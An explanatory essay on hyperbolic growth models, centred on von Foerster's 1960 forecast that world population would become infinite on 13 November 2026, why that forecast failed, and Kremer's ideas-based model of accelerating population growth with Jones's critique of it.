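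By Ord's theorem, this calculation does reach infinity at a finite date. Each step lasts until the next milestone and is about 34% shorter than the one before (45 years, then 30, then 20), so the steps add up to a finite total. Continuing the sequence gives infinitely many milestones by about 2103. Using discrete steps only changes the date of the blow-up. The yearly population model has no blow-up because its steps never get shorter.

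### What continuous models can still get right

A continuous curve can approximate growth closely for a long time before it fails. The continuous and yearly versions of the population model differ by 4% in 2060 and by about 15% in 2074, ten years before the blow-up. In the simplified Solomonoff model, the three-month floor has no effect for the first 45 months, by which time computers are 16 times as fast. Kendiukhov defends finite-time models on similar grounds.

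A forecast of a finite target may only need the curve to hold until it reaches that target. In the AI 2027 example, the curve reaches infinity at month 45. If every round of AI development takes three months, the curve must fail between months 42 and 45, because that round would have to contain infinitely many doublings. But the curve has already completed almost 26 doublings by month 42, and reaching the target of ten work-years takes only 16.3. A fixed generation time therefore doesn't refute the forecast by itself.

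The forecast would require progress per round to rise from about 0.7 doublings in the first three-month round to 3.8 in the round in which the time horizon passes ten work-years. Anyone who trusts the curve that far needs a reason to expect later rounds to bring so much more progress than the early ones.

Without assumptions about the form of the growth law, past data can't establish whether a quantity will reach infinity at a finite date. The blow-up condition depends on f at every level up to infinity, but any record covers only a finite range. Ord treats faster-than-proportional growth over such a range as some, but limited, evidence for a singularity. A quantity whose growth has followed A² so far could follow A log A at higher levels, or stop growing.

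## What did von Foerster predict in 1960, and what happened?

For centuries, world population appeared to grow at a rate roughly proportional to the square of its size, but it later stopped following this pattern. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted such a growth law to 24 estimates of world population and found that their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. For about three decades, the actual population matched or slightly exceeded the curve. It fell below the curve in about 1993, and on the predicted day it was about 8.3 billion.

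Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. His coauthors, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, were his students. None of the three was a demographer, and their argument starts from game theory rather than from records of births and deaths.

### People as one player against nature

Von Foerster and colleagues use "productivity" to mean births minus deaths per person per year, not economic output. With unlimited food and no dangers, productivity would be constant and the population would grow exponentially. Biologists usually assume that crowding lowers productivity in a real environment. If it falls linearly as the population grows, the population follows a logistic curve and levels off. Von Foerster and colleagues accept this for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes. These organisms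 can't coordinate, so they compete for a limited supply, and one's gain is roughly another's loss.

People can communicate, which lets them form coalitions. If the links become strong enough, the authors argue, the whole population acts like a single player in a two-player game with nature as the opponent. Each new arrival then makes the coalition stronger instead of just taking a share of what there is. As signs of this they point to the build-up of societies over recorded history, the growth of cities and the spread of mass communication. Productivity should therefore rise with the number of people. (The economist Michael Kremer later explained the same pattern through the production of new ideas.)

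The authors didn't measure this effect separately. They simply wrote productivity, a, as a power of the population, N:

a = a0N^(1/k)

Here a0 and k are constants to fit to the data, and 1/k is the feedback exponent, ε. The population then follows the same hyperbola as before, in the authors' notation:

N = K/τ^k

where τ is the time left before the blow-up date, t0. The authors call t0 "doomsday" and τ "dooms-time".

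The coalition argument supports only the claim that productivity rises with population, not that it follows a power law. Productivity proportional to log N would also rise with every extra person, but the population would stay finite at every date, as under the A log A law. Von Foerster and his coauthors called their choice of a power law tentative, but it made a doomsday inevitable.

### Fitting the 24 estimates

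Von Foerster and his coauthors searched the literature for estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, a span of about 100 generations. They used world totals so that migration and local fluctuations would largely cancel out, and they discarded estimates that seemed to be copies of others. According to an endnote, they left 1958 out of the calculation.

They then used least squares, which picks the curve with the smallest total squared error, to find all three constants at once.

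| Constant | Fitted value | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| t0 | 2026.87 ± 5.50 | The blow-up date |
| K | (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11 | The scale of the population |
| k | 0.990 ± 0.009 | The feedback exponent, ε = 1/k, about 1.01 |

The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7% (the root mean square deviation), a close fit for such a simple formula and such a long record.

Because k is close to 1, the curve has almost the same shape as the earlier 100-year example, and the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. At the start of 1960, with 66.9 years left, the formula gives 2.8 billion people growing at 1.5% a year.

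The paper gives the time to the next doubling as 0.445τ, which appears to be an arithmetical slip. The authors' own general formula is (1 - 2^(-1/k))τ, and with k = 0.990 that comes to 0.503τ. From the start of 1960 the next doubling should therefore take about 33.7 years, until the autumn of 1993. The printed figure would put it in late 1989. (The printed value of a0, 5.5 × 10^-12, looks wrong too, because the fitted K and k imply about 4.3 × 10^-12. Neither slip affects the blow-up date.)

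### What came from the equation and what came from the data

Every curve of this form has a doomsday, so fitting one to the 24 estimates could not test whether a doomsday would occur. A nearly exponential record would still have produced a date, but a very distant one, along with a very large k. The margin of ±5.50 years, which runs from May 2021 to May 2032, reflects the scatter of the estimates around the curve and doesn't account for the possibility that the curve is the wrong one.

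The data did determine the predicted date, and they put k close to 1, though the model allowed other values. Von Foerster and his coauthors had described productivity as a "weak" function of population, but in their fit it was almost proportional to population.

Although the data covered two thousand years, most of the information about the blow-up date came from recent estimates. Moving t0 five years later, with K and k fixed, changes the formula's value by 0.25% for the year 0, 2% for 1800 and 6% for 1950. With a typical scatter of 7%, the early estimates can't distinguish between blow-up dates a few years apart. They help indirectly, by constraining K and k.

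As evidence that the date was stable, von Foerster and his coauthors claimed that earlier rulers could have predicted it from the same equation and the population evidence of their own times: Charlemagne to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They estimated their own error at about 10 years. These errors are roughly a quarter of the time then left until doomsday for Charlemagne and Elizabeth, and about a seventh for Napoleon and the 1960 paper.

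The authors don't show these calculations. Even if they are right, they don't test the prediction. Each ruler receives the hyperbola along with the data, so each is certain to find some date, and the standard of accuracy is the 1960 fit itself. The exercise shows at most that one hyperbola describes the record about equally well from several vantage points. (Other curves fit much of the same data.)

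Von Foerster and his coauthors also reassured readers that they were extrapolating "only 4 percent" beyond their last observation. That is correct in calendar years, since 68 is about 4% of 1,958, but badly misleading about population growth. On their curve, the population doubled fewer than five times between the year 0 and 1958, then had to double infinitely many times in the next 68 years.

More population data would have changed the predicted date but would not have eliminated the singularity. Bellina and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to population figures for the years 1000 to 2020, and it still reaches infinity in about 2084, even though growth had begun to slow decades before 2020.

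### Was the paper a joke?

Parts of the prediction were certainly meant as a joke. It named a specific day, 13 November 2026, despite a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. That day was von Foerster's birthday, as Nautilus notes in calling the exercise at least partly tongue-in-cheek. The fitted value of t0, 2026.87, does fall in mid-November, so the match may be a coincidence. But moving t0 by a few months would hardly have worsened the fit, and we can't tell from the published numbers whether von Foerster and his coauthors adjusted it.

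Von Foerster and his coauthors also ran the curve backwards for fun, which gave about 200,000 people a million years ago and a single "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, several times the then-estimated age of the universe. Discussing remedies for overpopulation, they regretted that people sent into space could not get a re-entry permit. In the paper's best-known line, they wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would have enough to eat but would be "squeezed to death".

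The curve predicts extreme crowding only shortly before doomsday. A year before, it gives 179 billion people, or about 1,300 per square kilometre of land, roughly the density of Bangladesh today. It reaches one person per square metre only about 11 hours before the end.

The historian Alan MacEachern, who has worked through von Foerster's papers at the University of Illinois, found that von Foerster and his coauthors had first planned to have humanity "choke" to death. He thinks the published word, "squeezed", was clearer and funnier. Von Foerster had trained as a magician in Austria, and he kept a straight face in public. When *Science* sent him a letter it planned to print, he mistook it for an attack and wrote a withering reply, which he had to revise in a hurry after learning that the letter was a joke.

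Other evidence suggests that the paper was meant seriously. Von Foerster and his co-authors handled the data carefully and defended their method against critics for more than a year. Their closing proposal is reasonable even if one rejects the equation. They argued that, since nobody wanted shorter lives, a stable population would require the birth rate to fall by about half, to slightly more than two children per family. They called the control mechanism a "peoplo-stat", after the thermostat, and admitted it would be extremely hard to build. Time described von Foerster's equations as "earnest and scholarly".

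MacEachern leaves the question of intent open. He also writes that von Foerster never returned to human demography after the exchanges in *Science*, although a 1966 report from von Foerster's laboratory is titled *The Numbers of Man, Past and Future*. Most plausibly, von Foerster and his coauthors meant the fit and the call for fewer births seriously, and included the exact day and the infinite population for effect. It would therefore be unfair to fault them because the population did not become infinite, and a fair test is how accurate their formula was at dates when it gave possible values.

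### Ahead of schedule

The first responses in *Science* were hostile letters from mathematicians and demographers, who called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), which adapts an article by MacEachern. The journal printed letters and replies in March and June 1961. All three authors signed the replies, but von Foerster's papers show that he wrote them alone.

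Some demographers objected that the doubling time could never be shorter than the nine months it takes to produce a baby, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). The objection is correct. A child also needs well over a decade to become a parent, so the generation time of the human population has a minimum, and growth can't reach infinity at a finite date. But the objection barely affects the rest of the curve, because the doubling time doesn't fall to nine months until the spring of 2025, when the formula gives about 120 billion people.

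Harold Dorn, another critic, wrote in *Science* in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". Von Foerster and his coauthors replied that April in a letter titled *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*. Demographers use "projection" for what would follow from stated assumptions and "forecast" for what someone expects to happen. The 1960 paper blurs the two. Its subtitle is a projection, because it says the population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown in the last two ...", but in the text von Foerster and his coauthors write that they can predict doomsday to within about ten years.

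Later population counts undercut Dorn's joke. In *Is Doomsday on Target?* (*Science*, July 1975), the mathematician James Serrin found the population ahead of the formula. Stuart Umpleby, a systems scientist at George Washington University, found the same in *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* (September 1987). His list of *Papers on World Population* shows that by 1990 he was writing of a "scientific revolution in demography", in which natural scientists had recognised the importance of communication and demographers had not. The physicist Richard Fowler also continued to defend the growth law, maintaining in *Binary Population Growth Processes* (1983) that the increase in world population depends on the square of the number of people alive.

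According to SciTechDaily, textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography cited the formula from the 1960s to the 1980s, usually at face value. In 1963 a witness from the chemical industry used it to tell a Canadian parliamentary committee that the world would need pesticides to feed its growing population. It also came up in a US Supreme Court abortion case in 1971, as a reason the government had no compelling interest in a larger population.

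The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, rounded to the nearest 0.1 billion. The last column gives the growth rate the formula requires at each date.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Growth rate in the formula (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.5% |
| 1993 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 2.9% |
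| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14% |
| 13 November 2026 | Infinite | 8.3 | Infinite |

The figure for November 2026 matches the "around 8.3 billion" in *Physicist Predicted In 1960 That Humanity Would Overwhelm Earth By 2026*, which TVOvermind published shortly before then.

Sources differ slightly on when the population fell below the curve. MacEachern puts it at around 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says it was still above the curve in 1994. Moffett (1994) gave a population of about 5.6 billion that summer, slightly below the formula's 5.7 billion. The population and the curve were so close for a year or two that the disagreement is within the uncertainty of the estimates. The population was 10% below the curve by 2000 and 70% below it by 2020.

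Serrin and Umpleby were right about the size of the population, but its growth had already fallen below the rate the formula required. World population grew from 3 billion in 1960 to 4 billion in 1974, or about 2.1% a year, when the formula required only 1.7%. It then took 13 years to reach 5 billion, according to *The day the world population reached five billion* (1987), a rate of about 1.7% a year when the formula required 2.2%. The population was about 13% above the curve in 1975, but only 6% or 8% above it by the time Umpleby wrote.

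The population started ahead of the forecast and grew faster than predicted for 15 years, building a lead that took time to disappear. The totals therefore still seemed to fit the forecast for about 25 years after growth stopped accelerating. Checking whether the percentage growth rate was still rising with population could have revealed the failure in the 1970s.

### Why the curve broke

The growth rate of the world's population peaked in the 1960s, within a few years of the paper, and has mostly fallen since. Growth slowed because of the demographic transition, in which death rates and then birth rates fall as societies grow richer.

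Before the transition, families have many children but lose many of them, so the population grows slowly. Medicine, sanitation and better food supplies then lower death rates. People go on having about as many children for a generation or more, so the population grows faster. Later, parents who expect their children to survive have fewer of them, and growth slows again. The Hungarian news site Origo, in *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), likewise explains the 1960 forecast by noting that growth had accelerated because more children survived, then slowed as birth rates fell, a change sped up by contraception and the move to cities.

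In 1960 much of the world was in the middle of this process, with death rates falling and birth rates still high. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that the gap between the two rates was "widening every minute", but they treated this as a lasting result of population growth.

This couldn't continue, because the growth rate is the birth rate minus the death rate. Falling death rates can raise it only until almost nobody dies, and after that birth rates have to rise. In the early 1960s the world had roughly 35 births a year for every 1,000 people. At that birth rate, the population could have grown by at most 3.5% a year, even if nobody had died. The formula requires faster growth than that from about 1998 onwards. To follow the curve into the new century, people would have needed to have more children than in 1960, and then more again every year, whereas the acceleration up to that point had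 come mainly from fewer deaths.

Birth rates fell instead, and faster than specialists expected. United Nations demographers had expected population growth of 1.73% a year for the first half of the 1990s. They lowered that to 1.57% in 1994 and later found the true rate was 1.48%. The formula required nearly 3%. Origo reports that the UN's latest projections have the population peaking at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then declining.

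The coalition argument was partly right. Cooperation and technology helped bring death rates down, and food production kept up with the population. Von Foerster and his colleagues had mocked the "pessimists" who expected mass starvation, and on that question they did better than the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrote in *The Population Bomb* in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and 1980s. But they wrongly assumed that better living conditions would always speed up population growth. As people became richer and better able to plan their families, they chose to have fewer children, and prosperity became linked to slower growth.

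### Birchenall's extrapolation from 200 BCE

Javier Birchenall, an economist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, wrote an essay about the forecast that *Science* published in October 2026. According to Nautilus, he credits the formula with having "consistently outperformed conventional demographic projections", which kept underestimating population growth in the 1960s and 1970s. He finds no fault with the mathematics, but thinks the error was to treat the demographic conditions of one period as permanent.

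His best example is an imaginary observer in 200 BCE who extrapolates the growth that followed the invention of farming. That person would have expected the population to reach its present-day size by the year 1000. It was actually a few hundred million then, so the forecast would have been more than 20 times too high.

The example undercuts the story about Charlemagne. The 1960 paper's estimates, which start at the year 0, make it seem that one law had always governed growth, so an observer at almost any time could have found roughly the same doomsday. Birchenall's observer lives only a thousand years before Charlemagne but gets an answer that is wrong by at least a millennium. If both calculations are right, growth must have accelerated, slowed for a long time and accelerated again. Starting at the year 0 then matters a good deal, because it leaves out an earlier acceleration that did not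 last.

Extrapolations of this kind can still be useful. The 1960 formula was within about 13% of the true population for more than 30 years, a period in which the population nearly doubled. A government that used it in 1960 to plan for 1985 would have done well. But the formula was this accurate partly because its errors offset each other for a while. Its starting level and early growth rate were too low, and its later growth rate was too high.

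Birchenall ends with a doomsday of his own. Japan's population is shrinking by 0.77% a year, and by extending this to the whole world he gets the last human being on Tuesday 5 May 3108. (A steady loss of 0.77% a year would leave about two million people alive on that date, so the calculation must involve some further assumption.)

### Did the forecast avert itself?

A forecast can be well founded and still fail because people act on it. SciTechDaily reports MacEachern's argument that population fell below the formula's predictions because the world began to do what von Foerster and his co-authors had recommended. They had called for the birth rate to fall by about half, and today it is slightly less than half its 1960 level.

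It is much harder to show that the warning contributed to the fall in birth rates. The paper was famous, and it added to a fear of overpopulation that influenced governments. China, for example, limited most couples to one child from around 1980. But China's birth rate had already dropped steeply during the 1970s, and birth rates also fell in many countries that had no such policy. Some European birth rates had been falling since the 19th century. The spread of schooling, contraception and city life, and the survival of more children, explain the timing far better than the paper does. The world also has no peoplo-stat to hold its population at a chosen level. The birth rate has halved, but the population is still growing by a little under 1% a year.

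In his archival essay, MacEachern offers a looser version that is easier to believe. In November 1960 a pregnant woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who had read about the paper in *Time*, wrote to von Foerster. She argued that overpopulation would soon be under control if women could have only the children they wanted, and she described women whom doctors had refused to sterilise or had left with unreliable birth control. He replied that he agreed wholeheartedly and would use what influence he had. MacEachern suggests that von Foerster may have been counting on people to avoid disaster without coercion once they were free to plan their families, though he admits that the letters don't prove it. If so, von Foerster was right, but the paper itself discusses legislation and heavy taxes on large families and doesn't mention women's choices.

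Even the looser version supports the paper's advice but not its equation. Von Foerster and his coauthors assumed that productivity rises with the number of people who can communicate and cooperate. If cooperation also brought birth rates down, then beyond some point more of it lowers productivity, and the exponent that fitted the past has the wrong sign for the present. For a population of 8.3 billion, their equation gives growth of about 4.5% a year, roughly five times the actual rate.

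## Why did Kremer think population growth had accelerated?

The economist Michael Kremer thought that more people produce more ideas, which improve technology and let the world support more people. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), he showed that this loop can make the growth rate of population proportional to population itself. That is hyperbolic growth with ε = 1, almost the same exponent that von Foerster and colleagues had found by fitting a curve. Kremer also explained why population would eventually stop growing hyperbolically, so his full model has no blow-up date.

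### From ideas to a hyperbola

Kremer's argument depends on ideas being nonrival. This is the economists' term for goods that one person can use without leaving less for anyone else. Inventing the plough takes the same effort whether a thousand people or a million will use it, and every farmer can use the idea at once. Land is a rival good, because two families can't both live off the same field.

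Kremer first assumes that output, Y, depends on technology, people and land:

Y = A × N^(1-s) × T^s

Here A is the level of technology, N is population, T is land and s is land's share of output. (Kremer writes α for labour's share, which has nothing to do with the shrink rate.) The amount of land is fixed, so we can set T to 1. Dividing by N gives income per person, y:

y = A/N^s

Better technology raises income, and a larger population lowers it by crowding the land.

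His next assumption comes from Malthus. Population grows when income is above some subsistence level, ȳ, and shrinks when income is below it. In the simple version of the model this adjustment is instant, so income always equals ȳ. Each level of technology then supports exactly one population:

N = (A/ȳ)^(1/s)

Kremer considers one-third a generous estimate of land's share, s. With s = 1/3, doubling technology supports eight times as many people, and a 1% improvement supports about 3% more. In general, population grows 1/s times as fast as technology.

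The last assumption concerns invention. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, and each invention improves technology by the same percentage. The growth rate of technology is therefore gN, where g is research productivity per person. Combining this with the previous result gives

dN/dt = (g/s)N²

This is the general equation for hyperbolic growth with c = g/s and ε = 1. A population ten times as large has ten times as many inventors, so its percentage growth rate is ten times as high and it adds a hundred times as many people each year. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) credits Kremer with a convincing explanation of why the yearly increase in population was proportional to N² for most of history.

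If technology instead improved at a constant rate for reasons unrelated to population, then under the same Malthusian assumption, population would grow exponentially. Kremer therefore treats the acceleration as evidence that larger populations produce more ideas.

Kremer built on a 1988 model by Ronald Lee, which also produced accelerating growth but assumed a different motive for invention. Lee followed the economist Ester Boserup, who argued that people adopt new methods when crowding forces them to. Kremer objected that if this were so, people would have put less effort into invention as they became richer, but income and the pace of invention had risen together.

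### The regression of growth on population

Kremer tested the prediction on 38 estimates of world population, from 125,000 people a million years ago to 5.3 billion in 1990. Most of those between 10,000 BC and 1900 come from the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. For each of the 37 intervals between estimates, he calculated the average growth rate and compared it with the population at the start. The best-fitting line was

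growth rate (% per year) = -0.002 + 0.524 × population (billions)

Each extra billion people was associated with annual population growth about half a percentage point higher. The standard error of the coefficient was 0.026, and the intercept was statistically indistinguishable from zero, as the simple model requires. The regression accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. If population had no effect on technology, the coefficient would have been about zero and the intercept positive.

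The result held when Kremer changed the method or the data. When he gave more weight to longer intervals, over which random shocks tend to average out, the coefficient was 0.504, though the line then explained only 62% of the variation. Using only the data after 200 BC gave 0.537, and three other sets of population estimates gave between 0.50 and 0.82. He also estimated ε from the data and got values from about 0.9 to 1.4, with 1.03 for the weighted version over the whole record, but he warned that quite different exponents fitted almost equally well.

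Kremer's fitted coefficient implies a date for infinite population, though he didn't use it to name one. Starting from 5.33 billion people in 1990, the simple model reaches infinity after 1/(0.00524 × 5.33), or about 36 years, which is again 2026. This only weakly confirms the date predicted in 1960, because both calculations fit nearly the same law to much the same history.

The table below applies the coefficient to the population at different points in Kremer's record, omitting the negligible intercept. The last column gives the blow-up date implied by each population.

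| Date | Population (millions) | Estimated growth over the next interval (% per year) | Growth from the fitted coefficient (% per year) | Implied blow-up date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 | 0.0021 | About AD 37,700 |
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.069 | 0.0037 | About AD 23,300 |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.139 | 0.026 | About AD 2800 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056 | 0.089 | About 1120 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 1720 |
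| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 1949 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 2012 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02 | 1.58 | 2023 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81 | 2.33 | 2023 |

The law works reasonably well from 1500 onwards, but in 4000 BC population was growing about 19 times as fast as the coefficient implies. A single hyperbola with this coefficient can't pass through both the ancient and the modern figures. The fit still looks good because least squares measures errors in percentage points, and the error for 4000 BC is less than 0.07 points, compared with more than 0.4 for 1960. The 92% therefore mostly reflects how well the law fits the last few centuries.

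Kremer argued that the trend began before the industrial revolution. Population grew by less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then until the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from the year 1 to 1600. Growth sped up, but by much less than it would have if the growth rate were proportional to population. Between 10,000 BC and the year 1, the population was below 30 million for about 8,000 years. From the year 1 to 1600 it was never below 170 million, yet growth was only twice as fast.

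Some economists have read the same figures as showing small and roughly constant growth from 4000 BC until the modern era. *Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years* (2017) rejects this reading, arguing that a hyperbola also grows slowly for a long time and is easily mistaken for stagnation. Hyperbolas do behave this way, but Kremer's figures up to the year 1000 fit the economists' reading better. Growth averaged about 0.08% a year from 4000 BC to the year 1, then only 0.04% over the next thousand years, even though the population was far larger.

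### How good are the ancient figures?

Kremer's population estimates for dates before 200 BC rest on archaeology and anthropology, and his later ones draw on historical sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses. Most of his estimates come from an atlas. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, the economic historian Timothy Guinnane calls the atlas's figures before 1500 "little more than guesses" for most countries, and says the same of many later ones.

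The estimates Kremer used as a check show how uncertain the early figures are. For 4000 BC, Edward Deevey's 1960 figures give 86.5 million people, where the atlas gives 7 million. In Deevey's version, growth then dropped from 0.07% to 0.01% a year, just after the population had risen 16-fold. Kremer's model predicts the opposite, yet a regression on Deevey's figures explains 98% of the variation and gives almost the same coefficient. Agreement between data sets is therefore very weak evidence that the law held in ancient times.

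Kremer had two answers to the problem of measurement error. First, random errors should work against his hypothesis, because when a population estimate is too low, the growth that follows looks too fast, so small populations would seem to grow quickly. Second, the absolute errors in early growth rates must be tiny, because average growth over the 275,000 years after 300,000 BC must have been extremely close to zero, however many people were alive at the start.

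A harder problem is that the people who compiled the estimates may have filled gaps with a theory of growth in mind, so a regression could simply recover that theory. Kremer thought that McEvedy and Jones leaned towards a different theory from his, in which population jumps after a major invention such as farming and then levels off. Filling gaps by assuming exponential growth would also have biased the results against his theory.

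This reply addresses a bias towards particular growth curves, but McEvedy and Jones also often inferred a region's population from their view of its economy, and in those cases population and technology aren't measured separately. McEvedy and Jones also rounded heavily, so their errors aren't random in the way Kremer's first answer requires. Kremer's table has exactly 50, 100 and 150 million people in 1000, 500 and 200 BC, which gives steady growth of about 0.14% a year. If the middle figure were 80 million, growth would have more than doubled, from 0.09% to 0.21% a year.

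The broad acceleration doesn't depend on these details. Population grew by an average of 0.08% a year from 4000 BC to the year 1, when it reached 170 million. If it had always grown at that rate, there would have been only one person in about 24,000 BC. Humans had existed for far longer than that, so their earlier growth must have been much slower on average. Bad data are a much bigger problem for the claim that growth was proportional to population at every stage.

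### Regions that rising seas cut off

Kremer also tested his theory across regions rather than over time. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges that had connected the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. From then until about 1500, almost no technology could pass between them. If the regions started with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more people and, on Kremer's theory, should have advanced faster.

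| Region | Land (million km²) | Population around 1500 (millions) | People per km² | Density in the calibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.0012–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | – |

In 1500, the regions with more land had more advanced technology. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and the elaborate calendars of the Aztecs and Maya. Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

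Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the four inhabited regions would fall into this order only one time in 24, or one in 120 with Flinders Island included. This makes coincidence unlikely, but with only five regions, we can't separate the effect of having more people from the other effects of having more land. A larger region is also likely to have more kinds of plants and animals that people can domesticate, and a wider range of climates. The regions aren't entirely independent either, since Tasmania and Flinders Island were both once part of the Australian landmass.

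The ranking by density is less clear than the ranking by technology. Tasmania's density range includes Australia's figure, although Australia has more than a hundred times as much land. Kremer points out that more than half of Australia is desert, so its density on usable land was higher. His model also predicts little difference between the two, because ideas accumulate so slowly in small populations that 11,500 years would change little.

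Kremer tried to reproduce the regions' actual densities with his equation. He started every region at 0.031 people per square kilometre in 10,000 BC and chose c so that the Old World would reach its estimated density in 1500. The model then fits Australia and Tasmania well but gives the Americas less than a sixth of their estimated density. This value of c is also more than six times the one from his regression, and it would make the Old World's population infinite in about 1573.

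Kremer suggests several reasons for the mismatch. The predicted density of the Americas would rise to about 0.2 people per square kilometre if the world had 10 million people in 10,000 BC instead of 4 million or less, and if sub-Saharan Africa counted as a separate region because so little technology crossed the Sahara. The equation also leaves out wars, plagues and lucky discoveries. His comparison is much better evidence that more people meant faster progress than it is for a particular growth law.

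### Jones's objection: more researchers, but no faster growth

If the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of inventors, it should have risen sharply in the 20th century. *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, by the economist Charles Jones (1995), showed that it hadn't. The number of scientists and engineers in American research and development rose from fewer than 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s, so technological progress should have become about five times as fast. Economists usually measure this progress by growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. Over the period, that growth showed no clear trend in the United States or Germany, and it fell in France and Japan.

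Growth also appears steady in the longer American record. Jones fitted a constant growth rate to income per person from 1880 to 1929 and extended it to 1987. The resulting forecast was only about 5% too high. His estimates have wide margins, and average growth could have fallen by as much as 1.69 percentage points or risen by as much as 1.88 between 1880–1929 and 1950–87. But a fivefold increase from 1.8% would have been a rise of about 7 points.

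Ideas cross borders, so the effect may not show up in a single country. Jones replied that the number of researchers rose rapidly in all four countries, so adding them together would not help.

His target was a group of economic growth models from the early 1990s, but the objection applies equally to Kremer's simple equation for technology. Jones's solution was to change how past discoveries affect new ones:

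dA/dt = gL × A^φ

L is the number of researchers, and φ measures how much existing knowledge helps them. With φ = 1, each discovery improves technology by a constant percentage, as in Kremer's simple model. With φ = 0, each discovery adds a constant amount, which is a shrinking percentage as technology improves. For any φ below 1, technology can keep growing at the same percentage rate only if the number of researchers keeps rising. If that number grows at a steady rate, technology grows steadily at 1/(1 - φ) times that rate. Jones (1995) shows in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* that long-run growth in such a model depends on how fast the population grows.

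Kremer had already seen an early version of Jones's argument, and he built it into his own paper. His general equation for invention is

dA/dt = g × N^ψ × A^φ

The exponent ψ is above 1 if people become more inventive by exchanging ideas, and below 1 if they increasingly duplicate one another's work. While income stays at subsistence, technology is proportional to N^s. Substituting this into the equation gives a feedback exponent for population of

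ε = ψ - s(1 - φ)

With ψ = 1 and land's share s = 1/3, lowering φ from 1 to 0 reduces ε only from 1 to 2/3. If the model includes capital and land's share is a tenth, ε falls only to 0.9. Population growth is still hyperbolic in both cases, even though each percentage improvement in technology is much harder to achieve. Growth in the number of inventors offsets this difficulty, because a small improvement in technology supports a large increase in population.

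Jones's evidence therefore makes φ = 1 at least hard to defend as a description of modern research, but it does not refute the historical hyperbola. In *Growth* (1998), Jones accepts that the pre-20th-century evidence is consistent with both Kremer's simple equation and his own. He went further in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999), building a model of the very long run on the same link from population to ideas.

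We can choose values of φ and ψ that fit both periods. Kremer assumed that in the modern era technology improves by 2% a year while population grows by 1%, and that ε was 1 before then. With s = 1/3, this gives φ = 2/5 and ψ = 6/5. The values are not absurd, but the match doesn't test the theory, because two equations with two unknowns usually have a solution.

Kremer also considered whether technology might have accelerated by itself, regardless of population. Setting ψ = 0 and φ = 4 would give the same hyperbola for population. But it would also mean that when technology doubled, as it roughly did after the Second World War, its growth rate rose eightfold, and no such increase occurred. He did not rule out φ = 1, because the steady postwar growth might reflect temporary circumstances or problems in measuring technology.

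Other economists, such as Young in *Growth without Scale Effects*, accepted that growth hadn't risen with research effort but explained it differently from Jones. In their models, a larger economy has more kinds of products, and researchers are spread among them. If the number of products rises exactly in line with population, the number of researchers per product stays the same, and so does growth. Jones pointed out that this result depends on an exact match. If products multiply more slowly than people, growth again accelerates as population rises, and if they multiply faster, long-run growth again depends on population growth.

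Another objection is that China and India had huge populations but produced little modern research. Kremer answers that poverty may lower each person's chance of inventing something. An extra birth could then reduce total invention by making everyone poorer, but only if inventiveness rises faster than the cube of income, assuming s = 1/3. In his model, population grows over the long run because technology has improved, so income doesn't fall as population rises, and the link between population and invention remains. Comparisons between countries are also misleading where ideas can spread. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire and was much richer, but Belgians could use inventions from all over the world.

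### Why the full model never reaches infinity

The simple model assumes that population adjusts instantly to the level technology allows, which would require unlimited birth rates. Kremer's full model instead makes population growth depend on income. Growth is negative when people are starving, zero at the subsistence level, and highest at a moderate income, y*. Above y* it declines, because higher wages make time spent raising children more expensive and because parents invest more in education.

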